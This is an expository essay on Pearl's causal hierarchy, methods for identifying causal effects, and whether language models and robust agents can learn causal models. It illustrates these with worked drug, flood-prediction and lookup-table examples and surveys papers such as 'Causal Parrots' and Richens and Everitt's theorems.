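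Knowing the result of every experiment may not be enough to answer a counterfactual question. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a patient gets a drug (X = 1), and Y = 1 means the patient survives. U is the result of a second, hidden toss of a fair coin. In one model Y = U, and in another Y = X XOR U.

| | Y = U, no drug | Y = U, drug | Y = X XOR U, no drug | Y = X XOR U, drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
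| Patients with U = 0 | Die | Die | Die | Survive |
| Patients with U = 1 | Survive | Survive | Survive | Die |

In both models, half the patients survive whether doctors give the drug to everyone, to nobody or at random. But the models differ on what would have happened without the drug to a patient who took it and survived. If Y = U, her U must be 1, so she would have survived anyway. If Y = X XOR U, her U must be 0, so she would have died. A trial that found no effect on the survival rate would therefore fit both a drug that does nothing and one that saves half of all patients and kills the other half.

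Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, explain why the trial can't distinguish the two drugs. Randomisation lets us estimate the proportion of patients who would survive with the drug and the proportion who would survive without it, but not how many patients would survive either way. We can distinguish the drugs if we also assume that the drug never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived. Equal survival rates then mean that it never saves anyone either, so Y = U is the only remaining possibility.

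*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) notes that nobody can run an experiment in which the same person both receives and doesn't receive a treatment. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) show in *Counterfactual Realizability* that some counterfactual quantities can still be sampled, though researchers had commonly taken this limit to put all of them beyond direct experiment.

In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, patients choose between a human doctor and an AI doctor, and three quarters choose the AI. Of those who choose the AI, 90% survive, compared with 80% of those who choose the human. But an experiment that assigned doctors at random would find survival rates of 89% with the AI and 94% with the human. If the experimenters first asked each patient which doctor they would choose, they would find that patients who preferred the AI survive 90% of the time with it and 98%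 of the time with the human. Patients who preferred the human survive 85% of the time with the AI and 80% of the time with the human. The best policy is to give all patients the doctor they didn't want, which raises overall survival to 95%.

Because the experimenters record each patient's choice of doctor before it takes effect, they can find out how a group of patients would have fared with the doctor they didn't choose. They can't answer this counterfactual question for patients who have already died.

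### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that answers at one level almost never settle all the questions at a higher one. In their terms, a level "collapses" to a lower one in a given model if every model that agrees with it on all the lower-level answers also agrees on all the higher-level ones. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that the set of structural causal models in which any level collapses to a lower one has Lebesgue measure zero, under a suitable encoding that counts models as the same if they agree on every counterfactual. The theorem covers models with no causal loops and finitely many observed variables, each taking finitely many values.

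Lebesgue measure extends the ideas of length, area and volume. A line drawn on a page has zero area, so a dart thrown at random has no chance of hitting it, even though the line contains infinitely many points. The levels "almost always" stay distinct in the same sense, because the exceptions have measure zero.

The word "almost" is needed only for the step from experiments to counterfactuals, because observations alone never settle every question about interventions. Experiments do settle every counterfactual in a few exceptional models, such as one in which X is a fair coin and Y always equals X. Setting X to 0 then always gives Y = 0, so there can be no hidden differences between cases in how Y responds. Such models may have measure zero without being rare in practice, because the systems we deal with aren't random draws from the space of all models. A working light switch, for example,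 is close to being one of these exceptions.

In general, we cannot discover by experiment that a system is exceptional in this way. Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that no assumption strong enough to justify every counterfactual inference can be verified statistically, even with unlimited data from every ideal experiment. This holds even if we know the order in which the variables get their values.

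The theorem leaves a good deal open. It implies that lower-level data nearly always fail to answer some higher-level question, not that they fail to answer all of them. It also concerns what the data establish without further assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues explicitly deny that it makes causal inference impossible. (Nor does it directly settle what a language model can learn, since training text includes reports of experiments.)

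### Adjusting for a common cause

The most widely used assumptions take the form of a causal graph, which has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The graph's main assumptions are its missing arrows, because each one rules out a direct effect. An effect is identifiable from a graph and a set of observations if every model that has the graph and fits the observations gives the same value for that effect.

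Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented example in which some people have a natural resistance to a disease, and this resistance usually gives them high blood pressure too. Doctors prescribe a drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the rest. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. Researchers can observe blood pressure, treatment and survival, but not resistance. In their data, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones.

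The comparison is misleading because treated patients are much more likely to be resistant. In the graph, a path runs from the drug back to blood pressure, back again to resistance, and then forward to survival. Pearl calls a path like this, which starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment, a back-door path. His back-door criterion says that researchers can adjust for a set of observed variables Z if no variable in Z is an effect of X and Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y. In that case,

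P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

where the sum runs over every value z. Blood pressure meets the criterion here, so the researchers don't need to measure resistance.

| | Share of all patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal blood pressure | 76.25% | 1.64% | 30.66% |

If everyone took the drug, the survival rate would be

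0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25

and if nobody did, it would be

0.2375 × 0.70 + 0.7625 × 0.3066 = 0.40

Giving the drug to everyone would therefore cut survival from 40% to 25%, even though treated patients survive more than twice as often as untreated ones. About 74% of treated patients have high blood pressure, compared with only 24% of all patients. The formula corrects for this difference by weighting each group by its share of the population. The doctors were choosing well whom to treat, since 44% of patients survive under current practice.

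The figures alone don't show that we should make this adjustment. They could be exactly the same if high blood pressure were a side effect of the drug and no hidden factor affected any two of the three variables. Blood pressure would then be one of the ways the drug affects survival, so adjusting for it would be a mistake. The raw comparison would be correct, and the drug would raise survival from 32% to 74%. Whether the drug raises or lowers survival therefore depends on whether it affects blood pressure or blood pressure affects who takes it, which the data don't determine.

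### When the common cause stays hidden

Sometimes no observed variable blocks the back-door path. Researchers can still use the front-door criterion to identify an effect if they can observe how the cause works. Suppose an unknown gene inclines people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Researchers could still identify the effect of smoking on cancer by measuring tar in the lungs, if smoking causes cancer only through tar and the gene affects tar only through smoking.

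Smoking and tar then have no common cause, so the association between them is the effect of smoking on tar. To find the effect of tar on cancer, researchers compare people who smoke the same amount but have different amounts of tar, which blocks the path through the gene. Combining the two effects gives the effect of smoking on cancer, even though nobody has measured the gene.

The method works only if tar levels vary among people who smoke the same amount, and it gives the wrong answer if smoking also causes cancer by another route.

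For other graphs, Pearl developed three rules, called the do-calculus, for turning expressions that contain do(X) into ones that contain only observed probabilities. Later work proved the rules complete, so if they can't identify an effect from a given graph and data, no other method can without stronger assumptions. For example, suppose X affects Y, a hidden factor affects both, and researchers observe only X and Y. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models with this graph that produce identical observations, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other.

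Researchers may base the graph on earlier experiments, the order of events or knowledge of how the system works. They can also learn it from observations if they make other assumptions. For example, Ibeling and Icard mention that observations alone are enough to recover the whole model if there are no hidden common causes, every effect is linear and the random influences don't follow a bell curve. Researchers still have to justify those assumptions. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out" expresses this need for causal assumptions.

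### Is there more to causal understanding than intervention?

In 2003 the philosopher James Woodward based an account of causation and causal explanation on intervention. On his account, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y in at least some circumstances. He holds that explaining an outcome means showing how it would have been different if its causes had been different. By this standard, falling air pressure helps explain a storm, but the barometer's needle doesn't.

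Earlier accounts of this kind relied on human action. Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an experimenter might look up the air pressure and freely choose to set the needle to match. The needle would then still predict storms without causing them. Woodward rules this case out by requiring an intervention on X to be statistically independent of anything that affects Y by a route other than X. Here, the air pressure affects storms by another route, and the needle's setting depends on it. Woodward's interventions also don't need a person to carry them out, so his account can cover the moon's effect on the tides.

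Critics object that the interventionist account of causation is circular, because intervening on something means causing it to change. This would be a serious fault if interventionists like Woodward were trying to define causation in non-causal terms, but they aim to clarify what causal claims mean by relating them to experiments and to one another.

A harder problem concerns actual causation, or which events in a particular case brought about the outcome. Suppose two boys throw stones that hit a window at the same moment, and either stone alone would have broken it. Writing 1 for "yes", we have

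Broken = Stone A OR Stone B

and all three variables equal 1. Now suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a politician's tea as a precaution, but nobody has poisoned it. The politician lives, and

Alive = No poison OR Antidote

where all three variables again equal 1. The equations and values match exactly, so every intervention or counterfactual in one case has a counterpart in the other. Yet most of us would say that each stone helped to break the window, while the antidote did nothing to keep the politician alive.

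An interventionist can reply that the models leave too much out. If we add a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison, the two cases no longer match, because the antidote neutralised nothing, whereas each stone did strike the glass. This is a good reply, but it depends on knowing which variable to add, which requires some knowledge of how antidotes work. A system could therefore answer every question about interventions on the variables it was given and still be wrong about what kept the politician alive.

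## Can a system trained on text learn about causes?

The causal hierarchy theorem seems to limit what language models can learn. The argument has three steps:

1. A language model learns from observational data, because it receives text and does nothing to the world that the text describes.
2. Observational data alone can't settle what would happen under an intervention, or what would have happened had something been different.
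3. Therefore, a language model can learn only associations.

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, calls "virtually all" current language models "provably restricted to Level 1 inference", the level of association in Pearl's causal hierarchy. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, maintains that current systems don't really get past that level. Both follow Pearl, who argued in 2018 that a system which only optimises some property of observed data, whatever the property, can't get beyond association.

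The second step follows from the theorem. The first is ambiguous, and the conclusion depends on reading it in the wrong way.

### Reading about experiments

Suppose a text contains a long table of flips of the two coins described earlier, and the table fits three different causal models. The next sentence reports that an experimenter repeatedly turned X to 1 by hand, and that Y came up 1 on 80% of those flips. Only the model in which X causes Y fits this sentence, and a reader can work that out from the text alone.

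In this example, "observational" could describe either the words or the coins. A network in pretraining only observes words, since it has no influence on what people write. The theorem would apply if we asked what the author would have written had somebody altered the previous sentence. But we asked about the coins, and the words describe an intervention on them. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that experimental results are still experimental when we read about them in a paper someone else wrote. Less formal reports of interventions are common in ordinary text. Someone restarts a router and the connection comes back, or leaves out the baking powder and the cake stays flat.

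*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) argues that a language model can't reason about interventions if it learned only from "passive Level-1 corpora". This may well be true of a network trained only on tables of measurements, but no widely used language model was trained that way.

Pearl and Mackenzie wrote in 2018 that AI programs were still on the lowest level, but Pearl says in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023) that this restriction no longer holds, because text can contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. He had tried ChatGPT on an example from their book, in which a captain signals to two riflemen and either shot is enough to kill the prisoner. After some prompting, it correctly answered that the prisoner would still have died if the first rifleman had held his fire. Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model of its own. He thought it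 was citing what it had read and would have to start from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure.

Text also supplies the causal assumptions that bare data lack. A sentence like "smoking causes cancer by leaving tar in the lungs" describes part of a causal graph. For the words themselves, *Models with a Cause* proves that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model of how each token depends on earlier ones, given the order of the tokens and some standard causal assumptions.

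Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that training on varied text works much like experimenting. A network meets the same words in many different contexts, so it can learn which changes to a context affect what comes next, much as an experimenter learns by varying one circumstance at a time. But an experimenter sets the circumstance, whereas writers mention a falling barometer and a storm together because low pressure causes both. Adding "the barometer fell" to a story therefore makes a storm in the next paragraph more likely, even though moving a barometer's needle can't start a storm. To learn that it can't, the network needs some text in which somebody tampers with a barometer or explains what would happen if they did.

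### Having the right graph and the wrong numbers

Knowing the causal graph isn't always enough. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that correct causal assumptions guarantee nothing about interventions if a model is wrong about how common things are. In the drug example from Bareinboim and colleagues, just under a quarter of patients have high blood pressure, and giving everyone the drug would lower survival. Suppose a language model has the right graph and the right survival rates for each group, but has picked up the false belief that 60% of patients have high blood pressure. It would calculate

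with the drug: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.0164 = 0.61

without it: 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.3066 = 0.54

and recommend a drug that kills people.

A network may also fail to learn from the interventions in its training data. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) describes experiments in invented worlds where X and Y are negatively correlated although raising X raises Y. The experimenters pretrained models with six shares of interventional data, from none to all, and scored how well the models judged the direction of the effect. As the share rose, the scores were 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, so more interventional data brought no steady improvement. This result concerns what networks learn and doesn't rescue the argument from the theorem, which was about what the data contain.

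### Causal parrots

A better argument for scepticism is that text does contain causal information, but language models merely repeat it. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) develops this view using the finding that countries which eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, probably because wealth increases both.

In a simplified version of their example, a fair coin decides whether a country is rich. A country eats a lot of chocolate if it is rich and a second fair coin comes up heads, and it has many laureates if it is rich and a third fair coin comes up heads. Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate have many laureates, because all of these countries are rich. If somebody made every country eat a lot of chocolate, only a quarter would have many laureates, the same as before.

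A second system could have, as its only variable, a written description of the first one's causal graph. Reading the description is just an observation, but we learn from it that chocolate has no effect on laureates, so the answer to the question about intervening must be the overall rate of one quarter. Zečević and colleagues call the second system a meta structural causal model, meaning one whose observational data can be used to answer interventional questions about another system. They call this a "loop hole" in the hierarchy theorem. Encyclopedias and textbooks provide data of this kind.

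"Causal Parrots: Large Language Models May Talk Causality But Are Not Causal" conjectures that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the fact was in its training data and was the best continuation of the question. The paper calls such a model a causal parrot. It counts working out from measurements that temperature falls with altitude as understanding, but getting that fact from an encyclopedia as only knowledge.

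That standard is too strict if it means nobody can understand a cause they have only read about, since most people who know that smoking causes cancer have never analysed any data. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) describes the same process more favourably, saying that patterns in scientific writing track real causes because the writers understood those causes. The important part of the parrot argument is its prediction that models can't handle new cases.

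### Naming causes and effects

Some early successes were not evidence against this prediction. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues tested language models on the Tübingen pairs, a collection of 108 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, where the task is to say which causes the other. GPT-4 did much better than chance. But the collection was meant for programs that infer the direction from measurements, and the language models received only the variables' names.

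Zečević and colleagues object that the collection's own curators don't guarantee its answers, some of which are educated guesses. One pair consists of the week in which a measurement was taken and the protein content of a cow's milk. A more general worry is that the collection was already on the web when GPT-4 was trained, so the model may have memorised the answers, which would make its score worthless. GPT-4 could also have learned elsewhere that mountaintops are cold. Remembering that fact is real knowledge, but it doesn't require working out a cause any more than remembering a test answer does. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, concluded at about the same time that models could answer questions using existing causal knowledge but could not yet discover new knowledge satisfactorily.

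Memorisation can also affect comparisons between methods. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) compares a new method for finding causal graphs with an older one that relies on what a language model learned in training. The new method's advantage was smaller on CHILD, a standard benchmark that is probably in the training data, than on a dataset whose variables the researchers had constructed. Memorisation of CHILD could explain this, but so could other differences between the datasets.

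### What would count against the parrot view?

Zečević and colleagues say that proving their conjecture would require identifying the meta models behind the training text, showing that repeating causal facts is the best way to reduce training error, and showing that language models do repeat them. They consider the first two steps practically infeasible and tested only the third. But a model that reasons would often give the same answers as one that repeats facts, so this test can't distinguish between them. If a model correctly answered a series of questions about causal systems, and the answers appeared nowhere in its training data, that would be clear evidence against the conjecture.

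In one of their own experiments, they made up things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg", told models which caused which, and asked what followed. GPT-3 answered none of the six questions correctly, but GPT-4 answered all six. Presumably nobody had written about these things before, so GPT-4 had to apply a general rule to new things, which is a large part of what we mean by reasoning. A defender of the parrot view can reply that GPT-4 had read many arguments of the form "A causes B, B causes C, so A causes C" and copied the pattern. But if that also counts as parroting, it is no longer clear what the view's defenders are denying. Six short questions are very little evidence either way.

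Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) ran a better test in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* by writing all the training data themselves. They generated 59,049 structural causal models, each with four variables and a four-letter code, and trained a transformer to predict the next token in two kinds of text about them. One kind recorded interventions and their noisy results, such as the values of the four variables after the third was set to −1.5. The other kind gave the answers to counterfactual questions. For 1,000 of the causal models, the transformer was trained only on the intervention records.

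The network answered counterfactual questions about those 1,000 systems almost perfectly. Its average error was 0.016, about the same as for the other systems, compared with 2.2 for always guessing the average answer. It must have combined what it learned about each system from the interventions with a method for answering counterfactuals that it learned from the other systems. Butkus and Kriegeskorte also found that they could partly read a system's equations from the network's internal activity. In the example they present, they edited that activity to add a causal link, and the network's answers changed to match the altered system.

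The conjecture is therefore false for this network, which only predicts text. But the network is very different from a chatbot. Its language is tiny, the systems described in its training text all have the same simple form, and that text includes many examples of correct counterfactual reasoning. Results from models trained on ordinary text can look more like parroting. *Caliper* (2026) reports that accuracy on questions about interventions fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points across five small open models when researchers changed the words in a set of causal questions but kept the causal structure the same. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 61.8% to 52.0%, not much better than guessing on yes-or-no questions. Much of these models' modest success seems to have depended on familiar words.

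### Learning how to experiment

Knowing the results of past experiments is different from knowing how to run a new one. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a system could learn to run new experiments just by studying records of someone else's.

In their main experiment, a network could set any of five variables, A to E, and see how the others changed. A new random causal graph linked the variables in each episode. The network had five turns to experiment, and then had to make a particular variable as high as possible. It learned by predicting the actions of an expert program in recorded episodes, so it never acted during training. The expert set each variable once, worked out the graph and then took the best action.

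In every graph used for training, D had no influence on E, even indirectly, though a common cause could make them correlated. In the test graphs, E depended most strongly on D or on a variable that affected E through D. A network that had only learned facts about the training graphs would have ignored D. The trained network instead set D, found that E changed, and used this to raise E, earning close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to any of four simpler ones, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value or relying on correlations.

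The network needed to experiment during the test to do well. Networks that could only watch the variables before choosing an action did much worse, as we would expect from the hierarchy theorem. Performance on new graphs also depended on how many different graph structures were used in training. The main experiment used 1,277. With 428, the network did less well, and with 195 it did poorly.

A second experiment showed that explanations can resolve ambiguities that observations leave open. A network controlled a figure in a simulated room and had to pick up the right object. During training, the rewarded object was always the odd one out in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards didn't show which feature mattered. Some networks also learned to predict explanations that mentioned shape, while others learned to predict explanations that mentioned texture. Lampinen and colleagues then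 tested the networks in rooms where one object had the unusual colour, another the unusual shape and a third the unusual texture. The networks tended to pick the object that was unusual in the feature their explanations had mentioned.

Lampinen and colleagues also turned a related game into text and gave it to Chinchilla, a language model with no post-training. In each game, the model could change an object's colour, shape or texture to find out which feature earned a reward. It read four example games in which the answer was always one of two features, then played games in which the answer was the third. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations and reasoning. The researchers had tested ten sets of examples on games with the two familiar features and picked the best set. This shows that pretraining alone can be enough for a model to pick up a simple experimental strategy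 from good examples, but it does not show that a model would think of experimenting unprompted.

These results are evidence against both sceptical arguments. The network couldn't have been repeating a fact about D's effect on E, because its training data contained no such fact. It also learned something about intervening without intervening during training. But the records contained an expert's interventions, so the experiments don't show that purely observational data would have been enough.

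### Acting on the world

Most current language models also make interventions, in addition to reading about them. A coding agent, for example, changes a line of a program, runs the tests and receives the results, which are interventional data. In reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, such results change the network's weights and can have a lasting effect on its behavior. When a deployed model uses a tool, the result usually becomes part of its input for that task only, and the model must already be able to learn from it.

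A network that chooses its own actions also avoids a problem with learning from other people's records. Suppose pale patients are more likely to die, and doctors give them a strong drug but don't record their pallor. The drug will correlate with death in the records even if it helps, and a network that learns from them can't correct for this. If the network chooses the treatment, its choice can depend only on its input and on chance. Among patients with the same input, unrecorded pallor can't affect which drug the network picks, so differences in survival between drugs reflect what the drugs do.

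A network gets experimental data only about what it can act on, so an agent that edits programs gets none about vaccines. When a chatbot learns from human ratings, the intervention is its reply and the outcome is the rating. If raters approve of "smoking causes cancer", training provides evidence that writing this sentence causes approval. Nobody has changed how much anyone smokes, so anything the model learns about smoking still comes from what people have written and what the raters know. Even unlimited experiments can leave counterfactual questions open, as the untestable difference between the two drugs in the previous section shows.

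In his interview with Mackenzie, Pearl put reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". He said that a chess program can learn from many games that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, but it can't infer anything about a move it hasn't tried, or combine what it knows about two actions to predict the effect of doing both. This is true of a program that keeps a separate tally for each move. But neural networks that play chess rate moves they have never tried by generalising from similar positions, which needn't involve a causal model. Pearl's point is that a causal model would give a system a principled way to predict the effects of new actions, and trial and error doesn't guarantee that the system will acquire one.

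### What the training objective can't settle

Bakshi says that models that write out their reasoning before answering merely extend token prediction over a longer sequence and don't run interventions on a structural model. This is an instance of the redescription fallacy, the mistake of inferring what a trained system can't do from a description of what it was trained to do. The two descriptions are also compatible. Suppose a model receives the equation-solver's problem from earlier and writes out the correct steps to the answer, 13. It has predicted a sequence of tokens and also worked out the effect of an intervention, just as a student who writes the same lines has both moved a pen and solved the problem. Bakshi's better argument is the evidence that models do worse when researchers rename the variables or use unfamiliar graphs.

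Arguing from how a system was trained is sometimes legitimate. Millière and Buckner accept that training data and objectives can limit what a model learns, and they note that complexity theory can prove that transformers cannot perform certain computations under given constraints. The argument from the hierarchy theorem is also legitimate, and it would succeed against any system that had only passive measurements and no causal assumptions. Numerical forecasting is closer to that situation than language is. *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)* (2026) describes a network trained to predict the next values of several numerical series. In early experiments, its weights seemed to show which series influenced which, but this and related claims held up less well under further testing.

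A causal model of the world would help a network predict text, but that doesn't mean training has produced one. Training rewards correct predictions however the network arrives at them. For example, a network can predict some statements about smoking by memorizing that it causes cancer, which is easier than modelling how smoking affects the lungs.

Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptic, who agrees that language models produce new sentences and solve new problems but thinks they do so reliably only when the problems resemble their training examples. To refute this view, models would have to succeed on causal problems that differ from their training examples in ways that matter. Neither the training objective nor the hierarchy theorem can refute it.

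## Must a system that adapts well to change contain a causal model?

An AI system that keeps solving causal problems unlike its training examples, however its environment changes, might have learned what causes what, or it might only have a very large stock of rules of thumb. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a theorem that seems to rule out the rules of thumb. If an agent makes nearly the best decisions under a wide enough range of interventions, anyone who knows those decisions can use them to reconstruct a causal model of its environment. Richens and Everitt conclude that such an agent must have learned a causal model.

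### Reading causes from an agent's guesses

Suppose an agent earns £1 each time it correctly guesses whether a river will flood. A sluice gate upstream may or may not affect the river. The agent can't see the gate or the river, but before each guess the experimenter tells it whether anyone has set the gate open or closed. The experimenter also tells it the probability, q, that an operator will release water from a dam. A release always causes a flood.

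We know the payment rule and the agent's guesses, and we want to find p, the chance of a flood when the operator doesn't release the water. The total chance of a flood is

q + (1 − q) × p

and the best guess is "flood" whenever this is more than 0.5. If p is below 0.5 and we gradually raise q from 0, an agent that always makes the best guess will switch from "no flood" to "flood" at

q* = (0.5 − p) / (1 − p)

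Rearranging this gives p = (0.5 − q*) / (1 − q*), so we can calculate p from the point where the agent switches.

Suppose the agent switches at 0.375 when the gate is closed. Then p is 0.125 / 0.625, or 0.2. If it switches at about 0.167 when somebody has opened the gate, p has become 0.4. Opening the gate therefore doubles the chance of a flood, and we have discovered this without looking at the river. (If p were above 0.5, the agent would guess "flood" at every q, and we would need an intervention that prevents floods instead.)

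We can also learn how often the gate is open. If nobody touches it and the agent switches at about 0.286, p is 0.3, halfway between 0.2 and 0.4. So the gate must be open half the time, provided nothing else affects both the gate and the river. The general proof works backwards in the same way, from the direct causes of the payment to the causes of those causes.

An agent that didn't know about the gate's effect would sometimes earn less than it could. Suppose it knows only the overall figure of 0.3, and so always switches its guess at q = 0.286. When the gate is open and q is just below that, the chance of a flood is about 57%, but the agent guesses "no flood". It earns 43p on average, while the best decision would earn 57p. This 14p difference in average payment is the agent's regret. At q = 0 the agent has no regret, because "no flood" is the best guess whether the gate is open or closed.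 Its ignorance affects its earnings only under some interventions, which is why the theorem requires good decisions under many of them.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers every "local" intervention, meaning one that changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables. Examples are fixing its value, adding a constant to it, or switching it between 0 and 1. The theorem also covers every mixture of such interventions, in which chance decides which one happens, as with the dam. If an agent has no regret under any of these, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the payment, including variables the agent can't observe.

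If the agent has some regret, we can recover only an approximate model. When the regret is small, the model's error shrinks in proportion to it. With the gate closed, an agent whose regret can be as high as 10p might switch anywhere between 0.31 and 0.44, so our estimate of p could be anything from 0.11 to 0.27. If its regret never exceeds 1p, the estimate will be between 0.19 and 0.21. As regret grows, weak causes become undetectable first. If opening the gate raised the chance of a flood only from 0.2 to 0.25, the first agent's guesses might not reveal any effect.

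The theorem also makes these assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. Guessing "flood" doesn't cause one.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place.
- Whoever reconstructs the model knows the payment rule and the list of variables, and the list includes every common cause.
- No single decision is best in all circumstances.

Even then, the theorem holds only for "almost all" environments, in the same sense as the causal hierarchy theorem. One exception is an environment where one variable affects only the spread of a second variable, and the reward depends only on the second variable's average.

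The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment excludes robots and most other agents that take physical or other actions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a similar result without that assumption, for cases such as a robot that moves around a factory and transforms products.

The assumption that the agent knows which intervention has occurred is more contentious. Richens and Everitt defend it by arguing that adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so any knowledge needed for the easier task is also needed for the harder one. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where she knows all the patients have received a certain treatment, but she still has to know how it affects diseases and how diseases affect symptoms. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents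 Learn Causal World Model"*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that the agent in the theorem seems to learn of interventions directly, through a sense organ outside the world. Real agents have to detect changes with senses that are part of the world, so the changes can affect those senses too.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, drop this assumption. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same place, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must arrive there with different memory contents in each. They illustrate this with a small simulated world in which a corridor leads to a fork, and the agent has to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In half of the test episodes, the controls are swapped without warning, so that "up" moves the agent down. Networks without memory reached the correct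 end in 19% of episodes, compared with 75% to 88% for networks that had a memory and received no hint. When a network first arrived at the fork, its internal activity did not differ according to which controls were in force. After a network with memory had tried one arm and come back, a simple classifier could identify the controls from its activity at least 97% of the time.

This result covers what is inside the agent as well as its decisions, but it requires very little of the agent's memory. A memory that only logged every move would also differ between the two environments. Yamin and colleagues prove that one can decode the effects of actions from an agent's memory, but only if they also assume that the memory is good enough to predict how well each action would serve a range of test goals.

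Even a perfect agent needn't know the answers to counterfactual questions. The reconstructed model contains a causal graph and the probability of each variable given its direct causes, which is enough to predict the effects of interventions. But of the two drugs described earlier, one is useless and the other kills as many patients as it saves. As long as nobody can intervene on the hidden coin toss that separates the patients, the same decisions are best for both drugs, so an agent could make them all without knowing which drug it was dealing with.

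The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn to adapt in this way if the training data and the learner's assumptions together don't determine the causal structure.

### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers a different kind of flexibility, in which the environment's rules stay the same and the goals change. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can always observe its current state, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. A goal can be a sequence of steps, and the number of steps is its depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

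Under these conditions, we can recover the probability that any given action leads from one state to another. Suppose a robot succeeds in picking up a cup with probability p. We ask it either to press a red button and then succeed in at most k of 20 attempts, or to press a blue button and then succeed in more than k. It should press the button for the more likely outcome. If it presses blue for every k up to 6 and red from 7 onwards, then p is about 0.35. At that value, the chance of at most 6 successes is 42% and the chance of at most 7 is 60%.

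Richens and colleagues prove that the error in such an estimate is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

When p is 0.35 and the failure rate is 10%, the error bound is about 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.007 at depth 10,000. An agent that can carry out very long plans must therefore have very accurate information about what its actions do, even if it fails fairly often.

Short-sighted agents, whose goals all concern only the result of the next action, are exempt. Such an agent just needs to know which action is most likely to achieve its goal, so it will make the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 9% and 8%. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover even rough limits on these probabilities from its choices. Counting successes over many attempts provides the missing information about how large the probabilities are. In the flood game, which involves only one decision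 at a time, the known probability q provides it instead.

An agent can make long plans without knowing every causal relation in its environment. Suppose that pressing a button makes a light and a bell come on together 80% of the time, and otherwise does nothing. The light might trigger the bell, or the bell might trigger the light. Either way, an agent that wants both on, or only one of them, can plan well using the 80% figure. If somebody disconnected the bell, the agent would need to know which triggers which to predict whether the button would still turn on the light. Adapting to changes in the environment therefore takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in an environment that stays the same.

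### What "contain" means here

A lookup table can satisfy these theorems. For the flood game, it could list q in steps of 0.001 for an open gate, a closed gate and a gate left alone. That makes 3,003 rows, each containing either "flood" or "no flood". An agent could fill in the table by playing each row many times and recording which guess earned more. We could then recover the probabilities 0.2 and 0.4 from the finished table to within about 0.001. But no row records either probability, and the program that looks up the rows never calculates with them.

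Richens and Everitt describe an agent's policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, which is true of the table. The phrase means that the model can be worked out from the policy, not that the agent stores the model or uses it. The Alignment Forum post makes the same point with an example from economics. If a person's choices between gambles are consistent enough, an economist can calculate from them a utility function, a set of numbers measuring how much the person values each outcome. It doesn't follow that the person has these numbers in their head and consults them.

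This comparison understates the theorems in one respect. An economist can find a utility function for a consistent person who is wrong about everything, whereas these theorems recover the actual probabilities in the environment. An agent without that information couldn't have made the decisions. Any agent that meets the conditions of the 2024 theorem therefore has information about more than which things go together. Richens and colleagues note that a version of their method could recover an agent's mistaken picture of the world, but only if we assume that it has one.

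Changing the payment would show the difference between storing a model and merely having one that others can extract. Suppose a correct guess of "flood" now earns £3 and a correct guess of "no flood" still earns £1. An agent that stores the figure of 0.2 for a closed gate can calculate that it should now switch at 0.0625. An agent that only looks up rows in the table will keep switching at 0.375. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any payment that depends on the variables in the model. The table contains enough information to do this too, but somebody would have to extract the model first.

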